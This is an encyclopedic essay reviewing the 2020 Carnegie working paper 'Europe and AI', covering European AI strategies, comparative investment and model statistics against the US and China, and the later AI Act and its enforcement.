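# "Europe and AI: Leading, Lagging Behind, or Carving Its Own Way?": the 2020 Carnegie paper by Brattberg, Csernatoni and Rugova

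## The 2020 paper and the European strategies it surveyed

*Europe and AI* (2020), by Erik Brattberg, Raluca Csernatoni and Venesa Rugova, is a working paper on European policy on artificial intelligence (AI). The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, published it on 9 July 2020. The authors asked whether the strategies and funding that the European Union (EU) and European governments had put in place were enough for Europe to benefit from AI.

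Brattberg was then director of Carnegie's Europe Program, where Rugova worked as a research assistant. Csernatoni was a visiting researcher at Carnegie Europe in Brussels, working on security, defence and disruptive technologies, and had published an assessment of EU policy on AI in November 2019. The conclusions are the three authors' own, and Carnegie takes no institutional position on them.

When Brattberg, Csernatoni and Rugova wrote the paper, the coronavirus pandemic had thrown the EU's next seven-year budget into doubt, and the United Kingdom had left the EU but had no trade deal with it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had promised a law on AI but had not yet proposed one. The oldest national strategy they looked at was less than three years old, so much of what they assessed was still only planned.

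Brattberg, Csernatoni and Rugova worked from government strategies, EU documents, press reports and published statistics, and gathered no new data. This is a reasonable way to find out what governments meant to do, but it is less reliable for finding out what they did. The paper also contains a few errors where the authors relied on secondhand accounts.

Brattberg, Csernatoni and Rugova concluded that Europe's existing AI plans fell short. Europe had good researchers and a strong industrial base and was ahead on regulation, but it trailed the United States and China on many of the main measures of competitiveness. They thought rules and ethical principles could help European firms but could not be the main strategy. Europe also had to protect its research base, get governments to adopt AI early, and help startups grow. Above all, it had to digitise its economies and finish the digital single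 market, the EU's project to let data move and digital services and online firms operate across member states under common rules. No member state could pay for all of this alone, so they argued for a larger EU role.

Brattberg, Csernatoni and Rugova end with eleven recommendations. Five concern Europe's internal affairs: completing the digital single market, taking the lead on standards and regulation, earning citizens' trust in AI, building a Europe-wide network of AI firms and researchers, and aligning the national strategies. Three deal with security and dependence. The EU should weigh technological sovereignty (the ability to make its own choices about technology without depending on foreign suppliers) against the benefits of global supply chains, guard technologies with both civilian and military uses, and treat AI as part of its strategic autonomy. The other three call for close cooperation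 with the UK, a regular dialogue with the United States, and talks on AI ethics with the rest of the world.

### EU policy up to February 2020

EU policy on AI began with a non-binding declaration. According to the European Commission's *EU Member States sign up to cooperate on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), 25 European countries signed it on 10 April 2018 and agreed to work together on the main issues AI raised, from research competitiveness to social effects. The signatories were 24 member states and Norway, and the remaining member states joined later.

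On 25 April 2018 the Commission followed with a communication that set three aims for the policy: to keep up with the technology and get firms and public bodies to use it, to prepare people for the economic changes through education and training, and to provide an ethical and legal framework. In June the Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group of 52 people from universities, companies and civil society to advise it.

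The Coordinated Plan of 7 December 2018 was the closest Europe had to a common strategy. The Commission drew it up with the member states, and Norway and Switzerland were to take part in the joint actions. The plan provided for investment through a new public-private partnership, a fund to help startups expand and a set of leading AI centres. It would also create shared European data pools that complied with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Other measures covered the development of ethical AI and skills, including scholarships for advanced degrees and easier entry for foreign specialists. Every member state was to have its own strategy by mid-2019.

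This plan was nonbinding too, and governments missed the deadline. In Brattberg and colleagues' table of national strategies, only 14 of the 28 countries then in the EU had published a strategy or something like one by the end of June 2019.

The expert group had meanwhile given the EU its slogan. Its ethics guidelines of 8 April 2019 defined "trustworthy AI" as AI that is lawful, ethical and robust, and set seven requirements for it:

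- human agency and oversight, so that people can question a system and overrule it;
- technical robustness and safety, which includes resistance to attack;
- privacy and data governance, meaning control over the quality of data and over who sees it;
- transparency about what a system does and why;
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, including access for people with disabilities;
- societal and environmental well-being, so that effects beyond the individual user count;
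- accountability, so that somebody answers for the results.

Brattberg and colleagues called the guidelines a good first step but doubted that they would achieve much while they stayed voluntary. Self-regulation had already disappointed in the field of privacy, and they wanted companies and public bodies to be legally accountable so that people could challenge decisions that a machine had helped to make. To make its principles usable, the group that wrote the guidelines ran a trial of a checklist for developers from June to December 2019. More than 450 organisations and individuals registered. Common complaints were that the transparency requirements were vague, that some items repeated others, and that it was hard to explain how an algorithm had reached a decision.

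Ursula von der Leyen, who became president of the European Commission in December 2019, had promised legislation on AI within her first hundred days. Within that time, on 19 February 2020, the Commission instead published a consultation document, the *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, organised around two "ecosystems". The investment side, the "ecosystem of excellence", included more research, more cooperation between member states, and public and private money to get AI into use. For the legal side, the "ecosystem of trust", the Commission proposed binding rules for high-risk AI, meaning uses that could seriously harm people's safety or fundamental rights. The rules would cover training data, record-keeping, information for users, accuracy and human oversight, with extra conditions for identifying people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. Makers of low-risk systems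 would be able to apply for a voluntary label.

A draft of the white paper had raised the possibility of a ban on real-time facial recognition, but the Commission dropped this from the final version, which also left out military AI entirely. Brattberg and colleagues welcomed the white paper as a common reference point, especially for countries without a strategy, but objected that the Commission had not clearly defined "high-risk", a term on which the legal half of the scheme depended. It was also not entirely clear to them how the two ecosystems related, that is, whether the rules would help or hinder investment.

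The consultation closed on 31 May 2020, and the Commission planned to propose a legal framework in December. The paper appeared in between.

### The national strategies

Meanwhile, governments had been writing their own plans. The authors included a table of plans from nineteen countries, from Finland's in December 2017 to Norway's in January 2020. Seventeen of these countries were EU members when the paper came out. The authors looked more closely at seven: France, the UK, Germany, Sweden, Finland, Estonia and Czechia. They meant to compare government investment, private innovation, links between the public and private sectors, and regulation and ethics, but they did not score the countries, and some profiles cover one of these topics at length and barely mention another.

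France had the most state-driven plan. It grew out of a 2018 report that the government commissioned from the mathematician Cédric Villani, and it focused on health, the environment, transport and defence. President Emmanuel Macron promised 1.5 billion euros of public money by 2022. Brattberg, Csernatoni and Rugova rated the strategy among Europe's more ambitious because it had specific policies and a timeline, and they saw early results in the money that French AI startups were raising. But they were unsure that private firms would thrive under so much central direction. A central government can set the terms for AI in a few chosen sectors fairly quickly, but useful applications appear in many fields.

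Germany's strategy offered more money but less detail. Brattberg, Csernatoni and Rugova calculated from it that the government planned to spend about 500 million euros a year until 2025. The strategy named twelve areas for action without explaining how the funds would be divided among them. It emphasized moving research into industry, where Germany was already strong. The three writers thought the government had largely ignored the obvious obstacle that most German universities may not pay the salaries a top researcher could get in the United States or China.

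The British plan was a deal between government, industry and universities. Brattberg, Csernatoni and Rugova's main criticism was that it had no clear timeline for the investments. They also thought it did nothing to prepare for a Brexit that might cut British researchers off from European money, staff and data. They mistakenly gave the new funding as 603 million euros and the rest in pounds. The UK government's *AI Sector Deal* gives both amounts in pounds, with up to £603 million of new money and up to £342 million from existing budgets making up the advertised £0.95 billion. Their criticism of the timeline largely holds, though the government did set dates for some broader goals, such as raising research spending across the economy to 2.4% of GDP by 2027. The government has since withdrawn the deal, and the notice on its *Artificial Intelligence Sector Deal* page directs readers to the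 industrial strategy of June 2025.

Finland could not match these budgets and did not try to. Its ministers wanted the country to lead in practical uses of AI, which required a population that understood it. The best-known result is *Elements of AI*, a free online course for people with no technical background. A related scheme aimed to teach the basics to 1% of Finns, about 55,000 people, and then to reach more. Finland later announced that it would offer the course free to everyone in the EU, making it one of the few national measures in the survey that another country could use unchanged.

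Estonia put AI into public services, with a budget of at least 10 million euros for 2019 to 2021. The government counted at least 23 AI applications running in the public sector in late 2019 and wanted 50 by the end of 2020. One helped the police decide where to send officers to direct traffic. Brattberg, Csernatoni and Rugova saw the short plan as a useful test case for longer ones and held Estonia up as an example to other member states of what digital government could do.

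Brattberg, Csernatoni and Rugova also reported that Estonia's most ambitious project was an "AI Judge" that would help decide small claims in court. Their source, a March 2019 article in *Wired*, was wrong. In *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), the Estonian Ministry of Justice called the article misleading and wrote that no such project, or even ambition, had existed in the country's public sector. The ministry did plan to automate the "order for payment", a simple debt-collection procedure that accounted for around half of all civil cases, and it was using machine learning to transcribe hearings and remove names from published decisions. The three could not have read the denial, which came a year and a half after their paper, but they should have found a second source for such a striking claim.

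Estonia now has a procedure a little closer to the story, though it does not involve a machine weighing evidence. According to the AI Justice Atlas (2026), the procedure is semi-automated and covers claims of up to 8,000 euros, with a computer issuing orders based on what the parties submit.

Sweden had set broad goals without specific policies to reach them. Much of its strength came from private money, above all a Wallenberg research programme that planned to invest 520 million euros in AI by 2029. Czechia followed the EU's Coordinated Plan most closely, with separate objectives for 2021, 2027 and 2035.

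### Whether the plans added up

Brattberg and colleagues could not tell whether these strategies amounted to a coherent European approach. Governments had mostly written their plans with little consultation and no overarching framework.

The strategies hardly shared a definition of AI. A law needs a clear one so that companies know whether it covers their products. Brattberg, Csernatoni and Rugova feared that the meaning of the term would keep changing, but they did not offer a legal definition either. The one they borrowed from a Stanford study panel, which describes AI as the activity of making machines intelligent, would be of little help to a court.

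The goals were similarly loose. Many governments wanted to change the economy, schools and public services all at once, and some set few measurable targets. The authors conceded that good benchmarks for AI are hard to write, but without them nobody could later tell whether a strategy had worked or which country's approach was worth copying.

Member states also varied in readiness. Some had detailed programmes while others had no strategy, and northern Europe was generally ahead of the south and east. Governments sounded most alike on ethics, but even there their agreement was limited. Most called for ethical AI, but only a few mentioned inequality, human rights, disinformation or mass surveillance.

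Brattberg, Csernatoni and Rugova called for a forum where governments could compare experience, and for a revised Coordinated Plan that would condense and align the national strategies. They still did not want a single plan for every country, because variety could be an asset if it let each country work on what it did best.

This position is sensible, but "coherent" could mean either that the plans resemble each other or that they fit together. The European plans were fairly similar, and most included research centres, support for smaller firms, data sharing and some form of ethics. They fit together less well. Finnish courses, Estonian public services and German industrial research would complement each other, but nobody had arranged for them to do so, and the German, British and Czech governments each announced that their own country would be among the leaders. Ideas moved between national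 capitals and Brussels much more than money did. A German commission's guidelines on data ethics served as a model for the white paper, and Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who led the steering group behind Finland's strategy, also chaired the EU's expert group.

The paper's prominent example of governments joining forces, the Joint European Disruptive Initiative (JEDI), turns out to support its doubts. *Europe and AI* describes JEDI as a new Franco-German body modelled on DARPA, the US defence research agency, and says it had been "allocated" 235 million euros for 2018, with a later goal of 1 billion a year. JEDI had no such budget. Computable, a Dutch-language trade publication, described the 235 million as a sum that JEDI wanted. According to AFP's *'JEDI' calls on Europe to find innovation force* (2018), JEDI was an association of firms and research centres that hoped to raise money from governments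 and private donors.

JEDI's leader was still seeking funding in May 2018. In *Kernaussagen / Introduction orale*, Loesekrug-Pietri (2018) proposed to French and German members of parliament that JEDI run 10 to 15 projects in the first year for about 200 million euros, then 50 to 70 projects a year for about 1 billion. He complained that ministries were drawing up their own plans behind closed doors. A year later, the money had not come. JEDI's announcement on 1 April 2019 of 3 billion euros from Germany, France, the EU and others was an April Fool's joke. Science|Business reported in *Fake news? ‘Disruptive innovation’ booster makes waves with funding claim* (2019) that the Commission said it had no formal links with JEDI and gave it no financial support. All of this was public more than a year before the Carnegie paper appeared. JEDI survived, and JEDI (2023) described itself as fully independent,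 with funding from foundations and corporations.

France and Germany did cooperate on AI through their ministries, on a smaller scale. In October 2019 they signed a joint declaration on a research and innovation network. Two calls for projects followed, in 2020 and 2022, and funded 29 projects with about 25 million euros in total (French Ministry of Higher Education and Research, 2025). That is roughly a tenth of what the authors believed JEDI had received for its first year.

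## Measuring Europe against the United States and China

Brattberg and colleagues judged competitiveness in AI by market share, by investment and innovation, and by the strength of regulatory and ethical frameworks. They supported their claim that Europe led in regulation with argument, and their other comparisons mostly with figures, many of which came from consultancies, a business federation and the European Commission.

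| Measure | United States | Europe | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI startups (2018 study) | 1,393 | 769 | 383 |
| Private AI investment in 2016, billion euros | 12.1–18.6 (North America) | 2.4–3.2 | 6.5–9.7 (Asia) |
| Startups worth over $1 billion (2019 source) | 151 | 33 (EU) | 83 |
| Private research spending, % of GDP (2019 source) | 2.0 | 1.3 (EU) | 1.6 |

### What the 2020 figures can show

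The paper's "market share" comparison mostly counts startups and patents and gives no sales figures. Europe had 22% of the world's AI startups and the United States had 40%. Brattberg and colleagues concluded from this that Europe could be a major player if it completed its single market. But a startup count gives a firm of five people the same weight as a firm of five thousand. The European figure also includes the UK, which had more AI startups than any other European country and had left the EU by the time the paper came out.

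The number of "unicorns", startups worth over a billion dollars, is a better measure of company size. The EU had fewer than half as many unicorns as China, although Europe had twice as many AI startups. The unicorn figures cover every industry, so they don't show how AI companies in particular compare, but they fit the common complaint that European firms start well enough and then fail to grow.

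Patent counts have a similar weakness, because they don't measure the quality of the inventions. Brattberg and colleagues reported that China obtained 641 AI patents in 2017 and the United States 130. In 2024 China received 74% of the AI patents granted worldwide, the United States 12% and Europe 3%, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of AI statistics. Yet American patents receive 52% of the citations that later patents make to earlier AI patents, Chinese ones 30% and European ones 4%. Europe does badly on both measures, though citations are an imperfect guide to quality, partly because inventors tend to cite their compatriots.

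Private research spending measures how much companies across the whole economy invest in new products of any kind. The EU trailed the United States and China on this measure, as well as Japan (2.6% of GDP) and South Korea (3.3%). Brattberg and colleagues also cited the Commission's European Innovation Scoreboard, on which the EU overtook the United States for the first time in 2019. They did not explain how the two results fit together.

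The paper mistakenly attributes China's 2017 AI plan to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The source cited in its endnote is a notice from the State Council, China's cabinet. The difference matters a little, because a plan from the top of government binds more of the state than one ministry's programme does. The plan aimed to draw level with the United States by 2020 and to lead the world by 2030.

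Brattberg and colleagues attributed Europe's lag to a fragmented digital market, difficulty in attracting skilled people and outside investment, and a lack of commercial success. They did not estimate how much each cause contributed. They considered the digital market unfinished, although they noted that the EU institutions had agreed by February 2019 on 28 of the 30 laws in the 2015 digital single market strategy. They also noted that most of the money going into European AI came from within Europe. As evidence of the lack of commercial success, they wrote that foreign technology giants had bought many of Europe's best digital companies, such as Skype, Shazam and Momondo, which all went to American buyers. These purchases are also evidence that Europeans had built products that Microsoft and Apple wanted to own.

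"Europe and AI" also lists strengths: Europe's research, its industrial base and its robotics. The claim about research was already qualified, because China was publishing as many AI papers a year as Europe, and it has weakened since. Stanford HAI found that American institutions contributed to 46 of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2024 and Chinese institutions to 41, while no other country in the comparison had more than 15. In robotics, China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, and installations fell in Germany and Italy.

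### Private investment in 2016 and 2025

The investment figures are the paper's strongest evidence that Europe was behind. At the midpoints of the 2016 ranges, North America invested 15.35 billion euros, about 5.5 times Europe's 2.8 billion, and Asia invested 2.9 times as much as Europe. The ranges are wide, so North America could have invested anywhere from 3.8 to almost 8 times as much as Europe.

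The Commission's white paper instead gave single figures of 3.2 billion euros for Europe, 12.1 billion for North America and 6.5 billion for Asia. These are the highest estimate for Europe and the lowest for the other two, so the gap is the smallest the data allow. Brattberg and colleagues printed both versions, some pages apart, without comment.

In 2025, private investors put $285.9 billion into AI companies in the United States, $20.9 billion in Europe and $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford HAI. The American total was about 13.7 times the European one.

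The ratio of American to European investment rose from 5.5 to 13.7 over a decade, but most of that rise was recent. American investment grew by 160% between 2024 and 2025 and European investment by 7%. Taken at face value, these figures put the 2024 ratio at only about 5.6, so nearly all the widening happened in a single year. Much of it came from a few very large deals. OpenAI alone raised 40 billion dollars in 2025, almost twice the total for all of Europe. Without that round, American investment would still have been nearly twelve times Europe's, so the gap is real, but a ratio that can more than double in a year is an unreliable guide to long-term standing.

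The figures for the two years are also not strictly comparable. The 2016 figures come from a Commission factsheet, while Stanford HAI used Quid, a commercial database that covers companies with more than 1.5 million dollars in funding since 2013. The older figures compare Europe with North America and Asia, the newer ones with the United States and China. Leaving out Canada makes little difference, but adding India, Singapore, South Korea and Japan to the Chinese total raises it to 21.2 billion dollars, slightly more than Europe's.

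Europe's lead over China is also doubtful because the database leaves out Chinese state money. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that government funds put 184 billion dollars into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Even if that money was spread evenly over those years, it came to 7.7 billion a year, enough to cancel almost all of Europe's lead in 2025. Brattberg and colleagues had already noted such funding in 2020, when they described a 301-million-dollar grant from the city of Guangzhou to the facial recognition company CloudWalk. The database also leaves out what large companies spend on AI from their own revenue, and in China such companies, including Alibaba, build many of the best models.

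### Models, researchers and computing power

The 2020 paper does not measure whether Europe could build leading AI models. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable models released in 2025 by developers in the United States, 30 in China and two in Europe. One of the European models was French and the other British, so the EU's total was one.

Epoch AI, a research group, compiles the underlying list by hand. It picks models that advance the state of the art, have historical significance or attract many citations, so the list is incomplete, and another compiler might have added a few European models. The British figure in particular may understate British skill, because the tally by organisation counts the work of DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, as Google's. Neither adding those models nor crediting DeepMind's work to Britain would close the gap of 50 to two.

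In 2025 the UK, Germany and France together had 348 newly funded AI companies, more than twice as many as China's 161, according to Stanford HAI. Despite having fewer new companies, China released fifteen times as many notable models as all of Europe.

A shortage of researchers does not explain it either. Stanford HAI used a dataset that covers people outside China and identifies them by their AI papers, data and models. It counted 220,520 in the United States, 48,520 in Germany, 34,370 in the UK and 18,820 in France. The ten European countries with published totals have about 165,000 together, three quarters of the American number. Switzerland, Sweden, Finland and the Netherlands have more per person than the United States, while France and Italy have far fewer.

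The net inflow of these people to the United States has also fallen, from a twelve-month average of 324.6 at its peak in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. Germany had a slightly negative net flow, at minus 2.4. Skilled people may well have been leaving Europe in large numbers when Brattberg and colleagues wrote, but in 2025 these movements were very small compared with the number who stayed. Europe has about three quarters as many AI researchers as the United States and one fourteenth as much private AI investment, which suggests that a lack of money and what it buys now limits Europe more than a lack of researchers.

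Much of the money invested in AI buys computing power. Brattberg and colleagues listed computing power among the things an AI ecosystem needs and mentioned supercomputers when they described EU funding, but they gave no figure for how much Europe had. The omission was understandable in July 2020, because OpenAI had published GPT-3, the language model that showed how much scale could improve performance, only six weeks earlier. Since 2022 the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year, to the equivalent of some 17 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to an estimate published by Stanford HAI. A comparison that leaves out computing power now misses one of the main costs of building a leading model.

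Good regional figures are harder to find. The United States has 5,427 data centres, Germany 529, the UK 523 and China 449. Stanford HAI warns that these counts do not measure a site's size, computing capacity or usage. Germany's higher count therefore does not show that it has more AI computing power than China.

### Whether leading models are the right yardstick

Europe is losing the AI race badly, judging by the figures for money and models. People who take this view can add that the companies with the best models collect the revenue and attract the next round of investors. Brattberg and colleagues feared a similar vicious circle, in which researchers leave Europe because it lags in developing and adopting AI, and their departure slows it further.

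The opposing view is that most of the economic gain from AI will go to whoever uses it well, wherever the models come from. The United States provides some evidence for this. It leads in investment and in models, but ranks only 24th in the share of its population using generative AI, at 28.3%, while Singapore, which has a much smaller AI industry, is at 61%. Stanford HAI also estimated that American consumers get 172 billion dollars of value a year from generative AI, most of it from tools that are free or nearly free.

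By this measure, Europe is improving quickly from a low base. The share of EU firms using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal. Adoption varies widely by country, from 5.2% of firms in Romania to 42.0% in Denmark, according to figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, reported in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025).

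National figures for 2026 point to another large rise in AI use. In Germany 37% of firms with at least ten employees now use AI, up from 26% a year earlier, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). The Finnish share rose 17 percentage points to 55%, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). The Latvian share rose 6.3 points to 18.5%, but it was 62.9% among large firms and only 15.3% among small ones, according to Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026).

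These surveys count a firm as a user if it has at least one AI tool, so a company trying out a chatbot counts the same as one that has reorganised its factory around AI. The share of firms counted as users changes a lot with the question asked. In a Commission survey from October 2026, 42% of small and mid-sized companies said they used AI or "algorithmic management", meaning software that helps managers assign and monitor work. Most of them called their use limited and experimental, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026).

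It is still uncertain whether wider use of AI makes Europe richer. Colajanni (2026), in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, found that labour productivity was higher where more firms had adopted AI, with the strongest links for image recognition and process automation. Her fixed-effects regression removes lasting differences between the groups it compares, but it cannot rule out that firms adopt AI because they are already doing well. Eurochambres, which published the study, represents chambers of commerce that help companies adopt AI, so it has an interest in the result. Stanford HAI describes the evidence for whole economies as early and mixed, although studies of particular tasks have found gains of 14 to 15% in customer support and 26% in software development.

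Brattberg and colleagues wanted Europe both to develop AI and to use it, and did not say which mattered more. Adoption was arguably the better test, since they were asking whether Europe could benefit from AI, but they had the least evidence for it. They compared use across the three regions only once, reporting that European companies led American and Chinese ones in "robotic process automation", which is software that automates routine office work.

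However, the case for adoption assumes that European firms can keep buying the best models from abroad at a price and on terms they can accept, and none of these surveys can test that. Producing two notable models a year may not handicap Europe much as long as this access lasts. But if firms lost it, a high adoption rate would leave Europe more exposed, because more of its firms would depend on foreign models.

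## Trustworthy AI as a competitive advantage

Brattberg and colleagues put Europe ahead of both the United States and China only on regulation. The European Commission hoped to turn that lead into sales. It reasoned that if European developers built AI to high ethical and legal standards, users would come to prefer their products to American or Chinese ones. Brattberg and colleagues borrowed a phrase from Csernatoni's 2019 assessment of EU policy, which described trustworthy AI as a possible "silver bullet" for catching up.

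The argument has five steps:

1. The EU can regulate AI before anyone else does.
2. Its market is large enough to make foreign companies and governments follow its rules.
3. Buyers will prefer AI they can trust.
4. European firms are best placed to supply it.
5. Regulation therefore gives European firms an edge.

The claim about foreign companies and governments is the "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the EU's power to set rules that others adopt because the EU market is large. This is a claim about influence, and European firms could still lose sales even if every country adopted the EU's rules.

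As the EU's influence spreads its rules more widely, those rules do less to set European firms apart. They bind every company that sells in Europe, so an American company that complies can offer buyers the same assurance as a European one. European firms' remaining advantage is a head start, which Brattberg and colleagues called a "first-mover advantage", because they learn to comply before their rivals do. Economists call a similar argument the Porter hypothesis, after Michael Porter, who proposed in 1991 that strict environmental rules could push firms into innovations that would pay off abroad.

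### The authors' position

Brattberg and colleagues only partly accepted the argument that trustworthy AI gives Europe a competitive advantage. They called Europe's ethical and consumer-friendly emphasis "a major asset" but wrote that regulation could not be the main strategy. They thought consumers might more readily accept AI that respected their rights, especially in high-risk fields such as health care, transport and energy.

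Brattberg, Csernatoni and Rugova's views on how to regulate AI are harder to reconcile. They wanted binding law, yet they would have left low-risk uses to self-regulation. These positions are compatible if a clear line separates high risk from low. The white paper had no such line, as they complained, but they did not draw one either. They also criticised the white paper for taking an "overly legislative approach" to risk, particularly to high-risk AI. That objection is odd, since they wanted companies to answer to the law and high-risk AI is where the possible harm is greatest. Perhaps they wanted a lighter kind of law, but they never described it.

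Brattberg, Csernatoni and Rugova treated the GDPR both as a model for AI rules and as a constraint on European AI. It had influenced privacy law around the world, but it also restricted the use of personal data, which could leave European firms with less data for training AI and make early adoption more expensive. They still suggested that the GDPR could become a "unique comparative advantage", depending on how authorities interpreted and enforced it, a condition that made the prediction compatible with almost any outcome.

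Brattberg, Csernatoni and Rugova criticised the white paper for leaving out military AI, which was consistent with their advice to treat AI as part of Europe's strategic autonomy. The AI Act that followed also exempts military uses, along with defence and national security uses. In *The EU's AI Power Play*, Csernatoni (2025) argues that the national security exemption in effect lets governments use AI for mass surveillance at protests and borders. She attributes such changes to the law mainly to a coalition of member states led by France.

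### First to legislate, late to enforce

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. The law sets duties according to risk, banning a few practices, placing heavy duties on high-risk AI and leaving most other systems largely alone. The Commission describes it on its web page *AI Act* as the "first-ever legal framework on AI". That is fair for a general law, but China had binding rules on recommendation algorithms from March 2022 and on generative AI from August 2023.

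The act addresses most of the authors' complaint about the meaning of "high-risk". A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU safety law already requires an outside body to check, such as many medical devices. It is also high-risk if its intended use is on a list covering eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. These rules make software that ranks job applicants high-risk, but not spam filters.

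One exception keeps some of the old vagueness. A company may conclude that its system poses no significant risk despite being in a listed area, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A company may not do this if the system profiles people. The company makes and documents the judgement itself, and for most of the listed uses it also checks its own compliance. This is stricter than a voluntary code because authorities may demand the documents and impose fines, but it depends on their ability to do so.

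The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, delayed them until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment also banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of people.

The Commission presented the delay it proposed in November 2025 as simplification, while critics called it a retreat. eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, blamed institutional failure, because the two bodies writing the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance had missed their 2025 deadline. Daniel Abbou, president of the European AI Forum, an industry association, called the proposal "promising". But the Forum warned that the duties were still due in August 2026, which left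 only months for the EU institutions to agree on the amendment and for companies to prepare. A delay was reasonable, since it would have been hard to fine a small company for misreading requirements that the standards bodies had not finished explaining. But the delay also used up much of the head start on which the commercial argument relied.

National governments were also late in naming their enforcement authorities, which they were supposed to do by August 2025. According to 陈 (2026), in *欧盟首次就AI竞争力开会*, an article from the Chinese news site Guancha, Politico Europe reported on 8 November 2026 that 16 of the 27 had not formally done so. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had not chosen an authority at all, while the other ten had made provisional decisions that still needed approval.

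Denmark, where more firms use AI than anywhere else in the EU, still had no designated supervisor in August 2026, a year after the deadline, and Danes had no national route for complaints, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, has designated 15 authorities (The Irish Times, 2026). Specialist regulators may know their own industries better, but a company or citizen first has to work out which one is responsible.

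Enforcement is further along for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The Commission supervises these itself. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate them, restrict their market access and fine their makers up to 3% of global turnover or 15 million euros, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The unit that evaluates the models had 36 staff shortly before those powers began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

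The Commission has started asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, where these affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety campaign group. Several civil society groups urged EU leaders to use fines and removal from the market if necessary. They also objected that the most demanding duties depend on what developers themselves report, such as computing power and test results. Brattberg and colleagues had a similar worry about voluntary guidelines in 2020, and a small evaluation unit will struggle to dispel it.

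### Whether others followed

The Brussels effect can work through companies or through governments. Companies may apply EU rules everywhere because one version of a product is cheaper than two. Governments may copy the rules into their own law.

How far EU rules affect AI products elsewhere depends largely on whether companies can offer a separate version in Europe. A developer usually trains a model once for all its customers, so safety tests carried out for the EU are likely to benefit people elsewhere. It is much easier to switch off a feature or delay a launch in Europe alone. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, while Meta refused. The signatures are some evidence of European influence over American companies, but several signatories had already published their own safety frameworks, so it is hard to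 say how much the code changed.

Governments have certainly legislated since the EU did:

| Law | Start | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | January 2026 | Risk management for "high-impact" uses; notices telling people when they are dealing with AI |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days; protection for whistleblowers |
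| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

South Korea's law is the most similar to the AI Act. Both are general laws, and South Korea's "high-impact" category covers many of the same fields, including health care, hiring and loans. South Korea seems to have borrowed the EU's categories, but its law is less strict. It has no list of banned practices, and its maximum fine is 30 million won, or about 20,000 dollars, while the AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for banned practices. South Korea's law also took effect almost two years before the EU's high-risk duties are due to begin.

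The American laws look more like a separate development. They apply to the companies that build the most powerful models, however customers use them, whereas the EU's high-risk rules depend on the use. California's law followed an earlier state bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and New York's governor had the RAISE Act revised to be closer to California's law before signing it. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from The Paypers, describes the act's duties and its fines of up to 1 million dollars for a first violation. The Illinois law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

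These state laws resemble the EU's code for general-purpose models, under which companies also write safety frameworks and report incidents. But the code and the California law took shape in the same year, and both could draw on voluntary promises AI companies had already made. The EU may have helped by getting the companies used to such duties. That is a much weaker effect than the one Bradford described, and California would probably have legislated without it.

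### Whether buyers pay for trust

European influence, even where it exists, does not bring European firms customers. They would gain customers only if buyers paid more for compliant AI, or chose it over cheaper or better products, and only if the compliant supplier were European.

Good evidence that buyers do this is hard to find. Csernatoni argues that the AI Act fosters trust among businesses and consumers, which AI needs for its use to spread. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, likewise argued that regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on. Both claims are plausible, but neither Csernatoni nor Virkkunen supported them with data on prices, sales or market shares.

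The share of EU firms using AI more than doubled between 2021 and 2025, before any high-risk duties applied. Most firms evidently did not wait for a legal guarantee. A hospital or bank buying a high-risk system may be more careful than an office trying out a chatbot, so the commercial argument for trustworthy AI could still hold in a smaller market. Nobody can test this properly until the duties apply.

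One recent case counts against the idea that trustworthy AI is a competitive advantage. Ecosia, a Berlin company that makes a browser and search engine, announced in October 2026 that it would stop using models from the French developer Mistral and switch to better-performing open models. Its founder, Christian Kroll, said he was disappointed with Mistral's quality, and the company had run into repeated technical problems, according to 陈. A single customer proves little, but Ecosia is a European company with public bodies among its clients, the sort of buyer that should have valued a European supplier.

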